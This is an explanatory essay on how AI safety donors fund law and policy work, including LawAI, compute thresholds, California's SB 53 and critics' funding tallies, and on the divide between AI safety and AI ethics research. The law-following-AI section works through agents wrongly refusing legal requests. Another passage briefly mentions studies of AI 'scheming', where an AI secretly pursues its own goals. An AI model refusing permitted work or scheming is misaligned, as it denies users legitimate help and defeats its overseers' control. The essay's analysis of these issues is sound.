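LawAI grew from 20 to 28 staff in 2025 and has three teams, which work on American law, the EU's AI Act, and, in the case of Legal Frontiers, ideas that no legislature has requested yet. The teams share an approach they call "radical optionality", in which governments acquire information, staff and legal powers first and choose the strict rules later. LawAI favors this because a government that regulates too early may ban the wrong things, while one that waits may lose control. For example, its researchers have studied how to bring technical experts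 into the American government quickly during an AI emergency. The approach suits lawmakers who doubt the forecasts, because an agency that receives accident reports is useful even if superintelligence never comes. However, if a dangerous system arrives suddenly, a government with excellent information but no rules may still act too late.

Founders Pledge, which advises donors, recommends the institute in *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)* and stresses its practical help to legislators. They need lawyers who can draft AI rules precisely enough to survive a challenge in court, and few lawyers know the subject.

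### Fellows, professors and think tanks

LawAI also tries to produce more such lawyers. It received 6,089 applications for its research fellowships in 2025, up from 638 the year before. In 2025, two of its former research scholars joined the European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Two more former scholars and a former summer fellow were due to join in 2026.

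Open Philanthropy had started funding this kind of work much earlier. In May 2017 it recommended $1,536,222 for a fellowship, research and meetings on the governance of advanced AI at the University of California, Los Angeles, according to its *UCLA School of Law*. That was 13 times Asaro's grant. Open Philanthropy later recommended $846,265 for the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which tries to build up AI law as an academic field.

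The larger sums go to think tanks. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records a grant of $11,510,081 over two years from April 2025 to the institute, which works on technical standards, computing power and international agreements. Open Philanthropy also recommended $3 million over two years for the Center for Responsible Innovation, whose work includes "issue promotion", and $636,000 for AI papers, roundtables and briefings at the Tony Blair Institute. These grants fund work ranging from scholarship to something close to campaigning, and the donors' critics and defenders tend to cite whichever kind supports their case.

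Professors can affiliate with LawAI without leaving their universities. Gabriel Weil, who proposed punitive damages for near-catastrophes, is a non-resident fellow there, and its research affiliates include professors at Fordham, Alabama and New York University. An affiliation may involve little or no money, so it is weak evidence that a donor shaped what a professor wrote.

### AI agents that obey the law

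In the earlier example, a wine merchant's AI agent used an old password to cancel a florist's delivery. Liability law decides afterwards who pays for the flowers. In the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025, Cullen O'Keefe, LawAI's research director, and three co-authors argued that developers should instead build "law-following AI", agents that refuse to break the law even when a user tells them to. Logging in with somebody else's password is usually a crime, so such an agent would have refused to do it and looked for another lorry.

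The law normally places duties only on people and on bodies such as companies. O'Keefe and his co-authors separate duties from rights, so that a legislature could require AI agents to obey certain laws without allowing them to own property, sue or vote. This avoids much of the trouble with electronic personality in Europe, because the merchant or developer would still be liable and nobody would expect the agent to pay. The agent's duty would be a definite standard that developers could build to and regulators could test against.

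The idea's most serious use is in government. A ruler who wants to arrest his opponents illegally needs thousands of officials to cooperate, and some will refuse or talk to a journalist. If AI agents did those jobs and obeyed only their boss, that check would disappear. Alan Rozenshtein, a visiting fellow at LawAI, has warned that AI could concentrate power in the American presidency in this way. Winter made the case for law-following agents to a European Parliament committee in July 2025, arguing that voters can change laws, that laws have more democratic legitimacy than values chosen by a company, and that the agents would protect democracy from blind obedience.

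The first of several objections is that the law is often unclear. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 requests, of which 50 are illegal. It refuses 45 of these, but also wrongly refuses 2% of the legal requests, or 199. More than four out of five of its refusals would then be mistaken, and users would soon look for an agent that refuses less often. Developers could reduce the problem by having agents refuse only clear and serious violations, but a clever lawbreaker would then keep to legally ambiguous requests.

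Many offences also depend on what the offender knew or intended, and people disagree about whether a program intends anything. A court could instead ask how it would judge a person who had the same information and did the same thing. That would work for the stolen password, but less well for fraud, where guilt often depends on whether the defendant believed what he said.

The hardest objection concerns who interprets the law for the agent. If the president's lawyers do, the agent will approve whatever they approve, and the protection fails when it is most needed. Giving the job to the developer means a private company can overrule elected officials. Courts, the obvious alternative, take months to rule, and an agent may act in seconds. Winter's argument from democracy also does not apply in countries where the laws require persecution. LawAI proposes that agents obey "some set of laws" but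 does not specify which laws.

Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi extended the idea to treaties in December 2025. Two rival states could each promise to use only AI agents that refuse to violate an arms-control agreement. This promise would be harder to break secretly than an ordinary one, provided each side could check which agents the other was using. Checking would be difficult because software is much easier to hide than missiles, which states have already found hard to count.

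Henry Thompson, an economist who held a LawAI fellowship, took the opposite approach. In his model, budgets and government penalties can make an agent with strange goals behave normally, as they do with many people, so better institutions could make up for worse alignment. That may be true of an agent that needs money and can be shut down, but it does not help with a system powerful enough to ignore the penalties, the kind the donors fear most.

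### Regulating by training compute

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most dangerous models need a way to identify them before they hurt anyone. Many have chosen training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. According to LawAI, they chose it because compute can be measured, inspectors can detect the large data centres involved, suppliers can refuse to sell the chips, and only a few companies make those chips.

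A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every piece of text the model is trained on. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion pieces takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This model would exceed that threshold but not California's, which is 10²⁶.

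Reaching the Californian figure of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million if a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Even with 10,000 such chips, it would take about 290 days. A university or small start-up can therefore be fairly sure that the law doesn't apply to it, which is a great advantage of a numerical threshold over a vague standard such as "dangerous model".

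Compute is a poor measure of danger, and it gets worse with time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years, so a developer could then match it while staying below a 10²⁶ threshold. Developers can also copy much of a large model's ability into a small one by training it on the large model's answers. And a model can get better results by working longer on each question after training.

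The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against the thresholds in 2024, arguing that they were likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing. She had co-authored a 2023 paper that suggested 10²⁶ operations as one simple place to draw the line. Defenders, including LawAI's researchers, reply that a threshold should serve only as a first filter, which regulators use to choose which models to examine before deciding what rules should apply. That is a good answer for an agency with the staff to examine models, but it is less convincing when a statute imposes legal duties based on the threshold alone.

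Lawyers have other worries about the definition. A legislature that writes a number into a statute must pass another statute to change it. If it lets an agency change the number instead, the agency may face a claim that the legislature delegated too much power. Companies may also split the work. If one trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and another uses 6 × 10²⁵ more to improve it, the total exceeds California's threshold, though neither company exceeded it alone. California counts later modifications, but its wording leaves room to argue about whether the second company must include the first one's operations.

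### How the threshold reached a California statute

The threshold's path into law is unusually easy to trace. The 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation* had two dozen authors, including O'Keefe, who was then at OpenAI. Several worked for donor-supported groups, and others worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. That October, President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Politico reported that staff at the think tank RAND had helped draft the order, including its reporting requirements, and that RAND had received over $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND's head, Jason Matheny, had earlier led CSET at Georgetown, an Open Philanthropy grantee.

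President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025, but California state senator Scott Wiener had already used the number in a 2024 bill, SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, complaining that it covered only the biggest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics to advise him.

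In April 2025, LawAI sent this group comments on its draft report, covering definitions, whistleblowers, liability and insurance. LawAI wrote that it had recommended substantive changes and was satisfied with the final version, published in June. Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow the group's advice, and Newsom signed it in September. The law kept the 10²⁶ threshold and placed the heaviest duties only on developers above it that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risk.

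The strongest evidence of donor influence on SB 53 is the funding of one of its sponsors. In California, a sponsor is an organisation that proposes a bill or leads the campaign for it. One of SB 53's three sponsors, the Secure AI Project, received at least $520,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. LawAI's influence is less certain. It took part in the consultation and approved of the result, but that doesn't show its comments changed anything. Wiener's bill already protected whistleblowers in February, two months before LawAI wrote on the subject.

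SB 53 is also much milder than the bill Newsom vetoed. It omits that bill's shutdown requirement, which would have mattered most to someone worried about superintelligence. Leading developers had already promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety plans, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Donor-funded groups apparently had the most success with measures that burdened the companies least.

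Other states have since gone further. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in July that Illinois's SB 315 was the first state law to require independent annual audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

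### What the evidence of influence amounts to

Elsewhere, too, the records are better at showing who had access than who changed a decision:

| Case | What is documented | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Winter advised the European AI Office on the chapter about safety and security | Which provisions would have been different without him |
| Ban on state AI laws proposed in Congress, 2025 | LawAI briefed congressional staff and argued that the ban broke a Senate budget rule | Whether this moved any votes |
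| Trump's order against state AI laws, 2025 | LawAI's staff criticised a leaked draft in the press | Whether any official took notice |
| State and federal bills | LawAI drafted model legislation and reviewed proposals | Which bills used its text |

The European case is the strongest, because Winter had a formal role and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. The American ban is an example of views that merely coincide. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, and its opponents included Republican governors and child-safety campaigners who would have opposed it without LawAI.

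Governments ask outsiders for help partly because they have few experts of their own. LawAI notes that the main American AI institute runs on about $10 million a year, roughly a twentieth of what Meta reportedly offered a single researcher. Officials with deadlines will accept competent free advice, and donors decide which kinds are available. The best remedy would be for governments to hire more experts, as LawAI itself recommends for the European AI Office.

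### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

Rather than wait for legislatures to act, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

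The unfair-competition law is broad, but private plaintiffs can use it only if they have lost money or property. California's highest court held in 2023 that an organisation may meet this test by spending its own resources to counter the practice it complains about, so Public Citizen has a chance of meeting it. To win, it would also have to persuade a judge that building a frontier model is unfair in itself. The companies could defend themselves by citing SB 53, a law that donor-funded groups promoted. They can argue that California's legislature studied the same danger and chose to require safety plans rather than ban the models. Courts have refused to call conduct unfair when the legislature has permitted it, but SB 53 does not expressly permit development to continue.

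Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, is funded by gifts from members and foundations and takes no money from companies or governments. These are the sources of its general budget, and they do not show who is paying for this case. The group's concern about extinction is not evidence that AI safety donors are funding the case.

### The attack on the donors' money

The first widely read criticism was about people placed in government. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first class of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of technology experts working in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant catastrophes and licensing rules that suited the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy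 replied that it had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. This answers the charge that it gave them orders, but not the worry that a donor who pays only for people interested in one problem will get more attention for that problem.

In November 2025, David Sacks, then both a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, went further, arguing that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. According to Fortune (2025), he relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping groups that want to strictly regulate or halt advanced AI.

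Her totals have grown quickly. In Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's "AI panic", she counted half a billion dollars from effective altruist funders since 2014. Her total had passed $1 billion by the time Sacks cited her, and in October 2026 she published a map showing $2.879 billion.

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 71% of the latest figure, or $2.04 billion, and all other funders for about $835 million. The total includes both grants already made and projected ones. Coefficient Giving committed $519 million across 2024 and 2025, and much less in earlier years, so its share could hardly reach $2 billion without the $1 billion or more it expects to commit in 2026. Projected grants are a sensible guide to what donors could do next, but they can't have influenced a law that passed in 2025.

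The map is nonetheless a reasonable estimate of the field's size. When it opened, Manifund's database Trace, whose makers support AI safety, had recorded $2.8 billion in funding since 2003. The two sides mostly disagree about what the money means. A large part of it pays for technical work rather than lobbying, such as Resolution's $160 million for alignment theory, so the total is a poor measure of political power. Weiss-Blatt is right, though, that many apparently separate groups depend on the same few people.

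A rival count from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, is much less useful. It put the network's spending at $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion pledged. That total probably includes global health spending, such as mosquito nets, because Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had given just over $4 billion to all causes by late 2025, with the largest share going to global health, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. The group's figure of $611 million in donations combines money for candidates, political non-profits and AI safety organisations. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes these numbers and calls the newspaper coverage of them deceptive.

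### The replies

Tuna does not deny that the couple pay for policy advocacy and even lobbying. She compared AI to nuclear energy, which she thinks America regulated almost out of existence in response to early accidents, and argued that sensible rules at the start could prevent both the accidents and the overreaction. To answer the charge that Moskovitz profits from rules that favour Anthropic, the couple moved their stake in the company into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. By that November the stake was worth an estimated $500 million. The move removed their personal conflict of interest, but some conflict remains because their charities can still profit from the stake.

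The timing of donors' spending weakens Sacks's claim that they created public distrust. For most of the past decade donors focused on elite institutions, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and they only recently began paying for popular videos. Yet the Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. Two public warnings organised by donor-funded groups in 2023 may have contributed to the rise. ChatGPT also contributed by letting millions of people see for themselves what AI could do to their jobs.

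Critics also accuse the same movement of helping the industry. Sacks charged Anthropic with using fear to win regulation that would hurt its competitors. From the left, Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compared AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s. He argued that AI companies respond to evidence of harm by flooding the debate with possible future risks, as tobacco companies responded by asking for more research.

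Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by Scott Alexander, replies that many of the people giving the warnings have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, other researchers gave up valuable shares, and the heads of the AI companies were worried before they had companies. Alexander also cites a survey in which 72% of AI researchers wanted safety research given higher priority. Katja Grace, who led the survey, has long depended on AI safety donors, and Alexander evaluates grants for two of their funds, so neither is neutral. But the researchers who answered the survey were mostly academics with no such ties. The argument shows that the fear is sincere, but a company can still use that fear to its advantage, and Kayser-Bril's complaint does not depend on anyone lying.

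### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used Elon Musk's lawsuit against it to try to find out who was funding its critics. Musk had sued to stop the company's conversion into an ordinary business, and OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven non-profits, including the Future of Life Institute, the watchdog Midas Project, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which has received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

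Another was Encode, a small group that also sponsored SB 53. Its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home one evening in August with a demand that covered his private messages about the bill. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had supported Musk in court and that it was fair to ask whether Musk was funding the group. Calvin said Musk was not funding it.

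OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask the non-profits about Musk, who was both its opponent in court and a competitor. But it also demanded their messages with legislators about a safety bill, which had little to do with Musk, and a group with a handful of staff can lose weeks of work to such a demand. OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that the demands did not "seem great". The non-profits would have been less exposed if they had already published their donors, but full disclosure is also risky because it gives a powerful company a list of people to pressure.

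### What the industry spends

AI companies and their investors also spend heavily on politics. In August 2025 some of them launched a super PAC, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million, according to *AI Safety Newsletter #62* from the Center for AI Safety, a donor-funded group on the other side of the dispute. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's backers include the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wrote New York's RAISE Act.

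No single measure captures both sides' spending:

| Who | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| LawAI, 2025 | $5.1 million | Research, advice, fellowships and events |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, from April 2025 | $11.5 million over two years | General support for a think tank |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.8 million | Federal lobbying |
| Meta, 2024 | About $24 million | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
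| AI industry's political committees, by May 2026 | $140 million | Elections, with most of it unspent |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $20 million | A political group that favours AI safeguards |

The figure for the committees comes from the newsletter post *The Influence Machine*. The comparison partly supports each side. One donor-funded think tank receives about three times as much in a year as OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2024. But the industry's election money equals 27 years of LawAI's budget, and it may influence a politician who fears losing a primary more than a legal memo would. U.S. law bars charities from supporting candidates and limits their lobbying. Anthropic's gift also shows that the industry and the donors are not always on opposite sides.

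Both sides now pay internet personalities. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, drew about 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute also runs a fund for creators.

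On the industry's side, a marketing agency working for Build American AI, a non-profit tied to Leading the Future, offered influencers $5,000 per video to present Chinese AI as a threat. The newsletter Obsolete recounted that the agency approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers such campaigns. The agency looked for lifestyle creators with left-leaning audiences, and viewers would not have learned who had paid for the videos.

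## Relations with machine learning, AI ethics and other disciplines

Unlike most scientists, AI safety researchers can train outside universities and publish without peer review. Donors fund separate training programmes, forums and research institutes, so a student can enter the field, find a job and publish results while meeting few people who doubt its main premises. This lets researchers work quickly, but they hear less outside criticism. They also work mostly apart from AI ethics, where many researchers argue that talk of extinction takes money and attention away from the harm AI already does.

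### A field outside the universities

The separation began partly because universities were not interested. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics distrusted AI safety much as they would a stranger trying to convert them. By the time many of them changed their minds, the field had its own way of bringing in newcomers. Applications to MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and the programme is now almost as selective as Harvard.

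Much of the money for AI safety went into field-building. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events up to June 2026, puts field-building at $326.1 million, or 43% of the $764 million in grants it itemises. Both figures are rough, because the dataset includes only about $335 million for 2024 to mid-2026, less than Coefficient Giving alone committed in 2025, and counts some large government programmes as field-building.

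Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton studied how the community sustains itself, and published the result in 2024 in the journal *First Monday*. They call it an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Their study is an ethnography, a close description of a group's culture. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, lists the four activities they examined:

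- online community-building, through forums and career advice
- forecasts of how AI will develop
- research papers
- prize competitions

The activities support one another. Ahmed and her colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows debates on the forums. She decides on a career in reducing AI risk, takes a job building language models, and in her spare time reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Forecasts that powerful AI may come soon give her a reason to hurry. Prizes such as those the FTX Future Fund announced reward people who improve the forecasts. These contests invite criticism, but the funder chooses the questions.

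The study explains well how a small group came to have members in companies, universities and governments. It deliberately doesn't examine other communities, so it can't show whether AI safety is more closed than AI ethics or any other young field. Ahmed and her colleagues also argue that the community mixes moral convictions with claims to knowledge. That is a good reason to check the claims carefully, though they can be correct even if moral conviction motivated the research.

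### Speed and scrutiny

The newsletter Transformer concluded from interviews with researchers that ideas in AI safety do not get the scrutiny they deserve. Readers might expect it to be less critical of the field, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

The researchers had good reasons for leaving the usual system of peer-reviewed publication. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. Peer reviewers in computer science are also unpaid and overworked, and so many now use ChatGPT to do their reviews that a leading machine-learning conference has condemned the practice. Researchers who post on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, can get detailed comments much sooner.

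Those comments come mostly from people who already share the field's assumptions. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. In 2023 David Krueger, the machine-learning professor, listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing at the usual conferences. Some were too busy or did not know how to write such papers. Others said they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to. This is the most worrying reason, because it means they assume outsiders have nothing to add.

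One problem is repeated work. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find out what the individual parts of a model compute, ignore the mainstream literature and then rediscover known methods. Another problem is a higher risk of seeing what one expects to see. Researchers quoted in Transformer compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts about 50 years ago to teach language to apes. The experimenters hoped to find language and read too much into ambiguous signs. Someone who already fears deceptive AI may likewise read an odd answer as evidence of scheming. The researchers who made this comparison take scheming seriously and want better experiments on it.

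There is a little evidence about how often outsiders check the field's results. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) searched ten alignment papers for an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the main claim. None cited one. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28%. Only one person coded the papers. Navaie did not run the same check on ordinary machine-learning papers, so alignment may be no worse. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations.

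People inside the field share some of these concerns. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety*, and the mistakes they named included insularity, too much reliance on theoretical arguments and the promotion of fringe views.

Researchers outside donor-funded institutes also face pressure over what they publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication, and that most of their comments were about how the company would look. University researchers face milder pressure. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the editors of the *First Monday* issue on AI and power argued that the wealth of a few industrialists limits what mainstream computer science can publish.

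Engineers in ordinary machine learning adopt ideas from AI safety when they find them useful, even if they don't worry about superintelligence. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others developed the method in 2017, partly as safety research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it was a standard way to train chatbots.

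Speed and scrutiny conflict less than the field's habits suggest, because donors could pay for fast outside reviews. Paying three reviewers $1,000 each per paper would cost $3 million a year for 1,000 papers, or 0.3% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

### How far apart safety and ethics are

If a hiring program rejects qualified women, a safety researcher would typically ask why the program's objective differs from what the employer intended. An ethics researcher would ask whose past decisions the program learned from, who gains from using it, and how a rejected applicant can appeal. A good investigation would cover both sets of questions.

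In practice, few papers do. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers that appeared at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems. Roytburg and Miller then sorted the papers in steps:

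1. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". This left 11,831.
2. A language model read each title and abstract and removed papers that were mainly about something else, leaving 6,442.
3. Each paper got a score equal to the safety terms' share of all its matching terms. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term would score 0.75.
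4. Each author got a score in the same way from all of his or her papers.

By this measure, 2,874 papers were purely about safety and 2,959 purely about ethics. Only 609, fewer than one in ten, used both vocabularies.

Roytburg and Miller next examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. To test whether this could be chance, they shuffled the authors' labels 1,000 times while keeping the collaborations fixed. In a separate test, they kept each author's number of co-authors and randomised who worked with whom. The real figure was significantly higher than chance in both tests.

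The divide is real, but 83.1% probably overstates it, because authors' labels come from their papers. Suppose two researchers have each written two papers, including one they wrote together. If the joint paper is about safety, at least half of each person's papers are about safety. Co-authors therefore tend to get similar labels even if they choose one another at random. Shuffling the labels among authors removes this similarity from the baseline, so the real figure can exceed chance even if researchers don't prefer to work with their own side.

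Roytburg and Miller also describe these collaborations as between authors who work exclusively on one side. Two such authors from opposite sides could not have written a paper together, because it would have given at least one of them a record on the other side. The remaining sixth of the collaborations must therefore involve people with mixed records, who make up 51% of the authors in the network.

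The paper's other headline claim is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the communities. The detailed results are about authors, not papers. Two researchers who have never worked together may still be connected through a chain of co-authors. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers and counted how many ran through the authors with the most co-authors:

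| Best-connected authors | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Collaborations randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

When the labels are random, the top 5% still carry 86.4% of the chains. Nearly all of the concentration would therefore exist without any divide, because it comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect almost everyone. The difference of 1.7 percentage points is statistically significant but small.

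The length of the chains is better evidence of separation. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher are connected, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. The figure is 23.6% for two safety researchers and 15.0% for two ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. Safety researchers seem to form one fairly tight group, while ethics researchers seem to form a loose collection of smaller groups.

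The size of the gap is uncertain because of how papers were selected and labelled. In a test, the keywords had false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model removed many irrelevant papers, and people who checked a sample of 120 of its decisions agreed with more than 90% of them. But the final labels still come from the keywords. "Interpretability" counts as safety and "transparency" as ethics, although both can mean making a model's decisions understandable. "Meaningful human control" counts as ethics, although safety researchers have also used this phrase from the weapons debate.

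Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, which have no formal review and often duplicate conference papers. Many safety researchers publish only as preprints or on forums, so the study probably misses the most separate part of the field, and the true gap could be wider. However, shared authorship is a demanding test, because researchers can read and use one another's work without writing a paper together.

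### What each side publishes

A second count, by Silva and Oduro (2026) in *Whose Safety?*, used language models instead of keywords to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. They found that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences. About 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, and no safety abstract mentioned Black communities.

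The last result depends partly on definitions, because Silva and Oduro usually classified work on social bias as ethics. But they also point to papers about side effects of safety measures. For example, several researchers found that filters for toxic language can penalise speakers of African American English, and published this as ethics research. An engineer who reads only safety papers could build such a filter without learning of the problem.

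Most of the safety papers are not about superintelligence. Nearly three-quarters deal with interpretability, deliberate attacks on models, or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 are mainly about containing a hostile AI, scheming, dangerous abilities or biological risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reached a similar result from 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found by November 2023. The largest group was about coping with noisy or unusual data. Their search terms included "robust", which favours such work, but they are still right that much of AI safety continues ordinary safety engineering. They worry that equating the field with preventing extinction will put off engineers who doubt that danger but want reliable systems.

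### The charge of distraction

The sharpest dispute between the communities is over priorities. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who left Google in a conflict over a paper on the risks of large language models, has argued at greater length for focusing on present risks, together with the philosopher Émile Torres.

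Gebru and Torres (2024) trace AI safety to a group of movements they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. As Silva and Oduro summarise the argument, these movements adopted the early eugenicists' practice of ranking people by intelligence, and most of their followers hope that superintelligence will create a utopia. A technology powerful enough to do that could also destroy humanity. Gebru and Torres think this fear has given believers a reason to build it first rather than deterring them.

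Whether an AI might escape human control depends on how such systems work, so the history can't settle that question. The criticism of priorities is stronger. If someone expects 100 trillion people to live in the future and counts them all equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth 100,000 lives, twice as much as a programme certain to save 50,000 people today. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute made a simpler version of the argument when an interviewer asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, saying that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

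The case for working to prevent human extinction does not depend on counting future people. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive now amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The two sides therefore disagree partly about values and partly about whether 1% is roughly right.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the further claim that talk of extinction detracts from work on present harms. For the claim to hold, the supposed effect has to exist, the talk has to have caused it, and it has to come at the expense of work on present harms. Investment in AI and warnings of extinction rose at the same time, for instance, but the release of ChatGPT could explain both.

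### Attention and money

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the general public from AI's present harms. In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present effects on society, or about its benefits. People were much more concerned about immediate risks than about extinction. The headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms.

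This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, but it does not cover years of exposure to such headlines. The participants were also not deciding how to spend anything, and although a person can worry about two things at once, money spent on one is not available for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

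AI safety funding takes money from AI ethics only if that money would otherwise have gone there, which seems unlikely for the largest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. They also fund global health and farm animal welfare, so their safety grants are more likely to displace grants in those areas than research on biased software. AI ethics also has its own donors. In October 2025, ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, pledged $500 million over five years to give the public more say over AI. That is about $100 million a year for many kinds of work, roughly a fifth of what AI safety received from its main donors in 2025. This gap does not show that AI safety took money from AI ethics.

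The publication counts don't show a loss either. Ethics papers at the ten conferences Silva and Oduro studied rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, somewhat faster than the conferences grew. The counts can't rule out that there would have been more without the boom in safety. Research also doesn't follow grants closely. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that papers on mechanistic interpretability rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, but records only about $1 million in grants for the subject. Companies and universities probably paid for most of that work themselves.

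The charge is more convincing for public institutions, whose staff and budgets are limited. When the British government renamed its AI institute in 2025, it also ruled out work on bias. Most safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Silva and Oduro identify only two, from Nvidia and Cohere, that cover discrimination. A regulator who builds on the other frameworks will have no ready-made test for whether a system treats Black applicants unfairly. Donors are partly responsible because they helped make catastrophic risk a subject for governments, but the British decision also suited a government that wanted to talk about national security.

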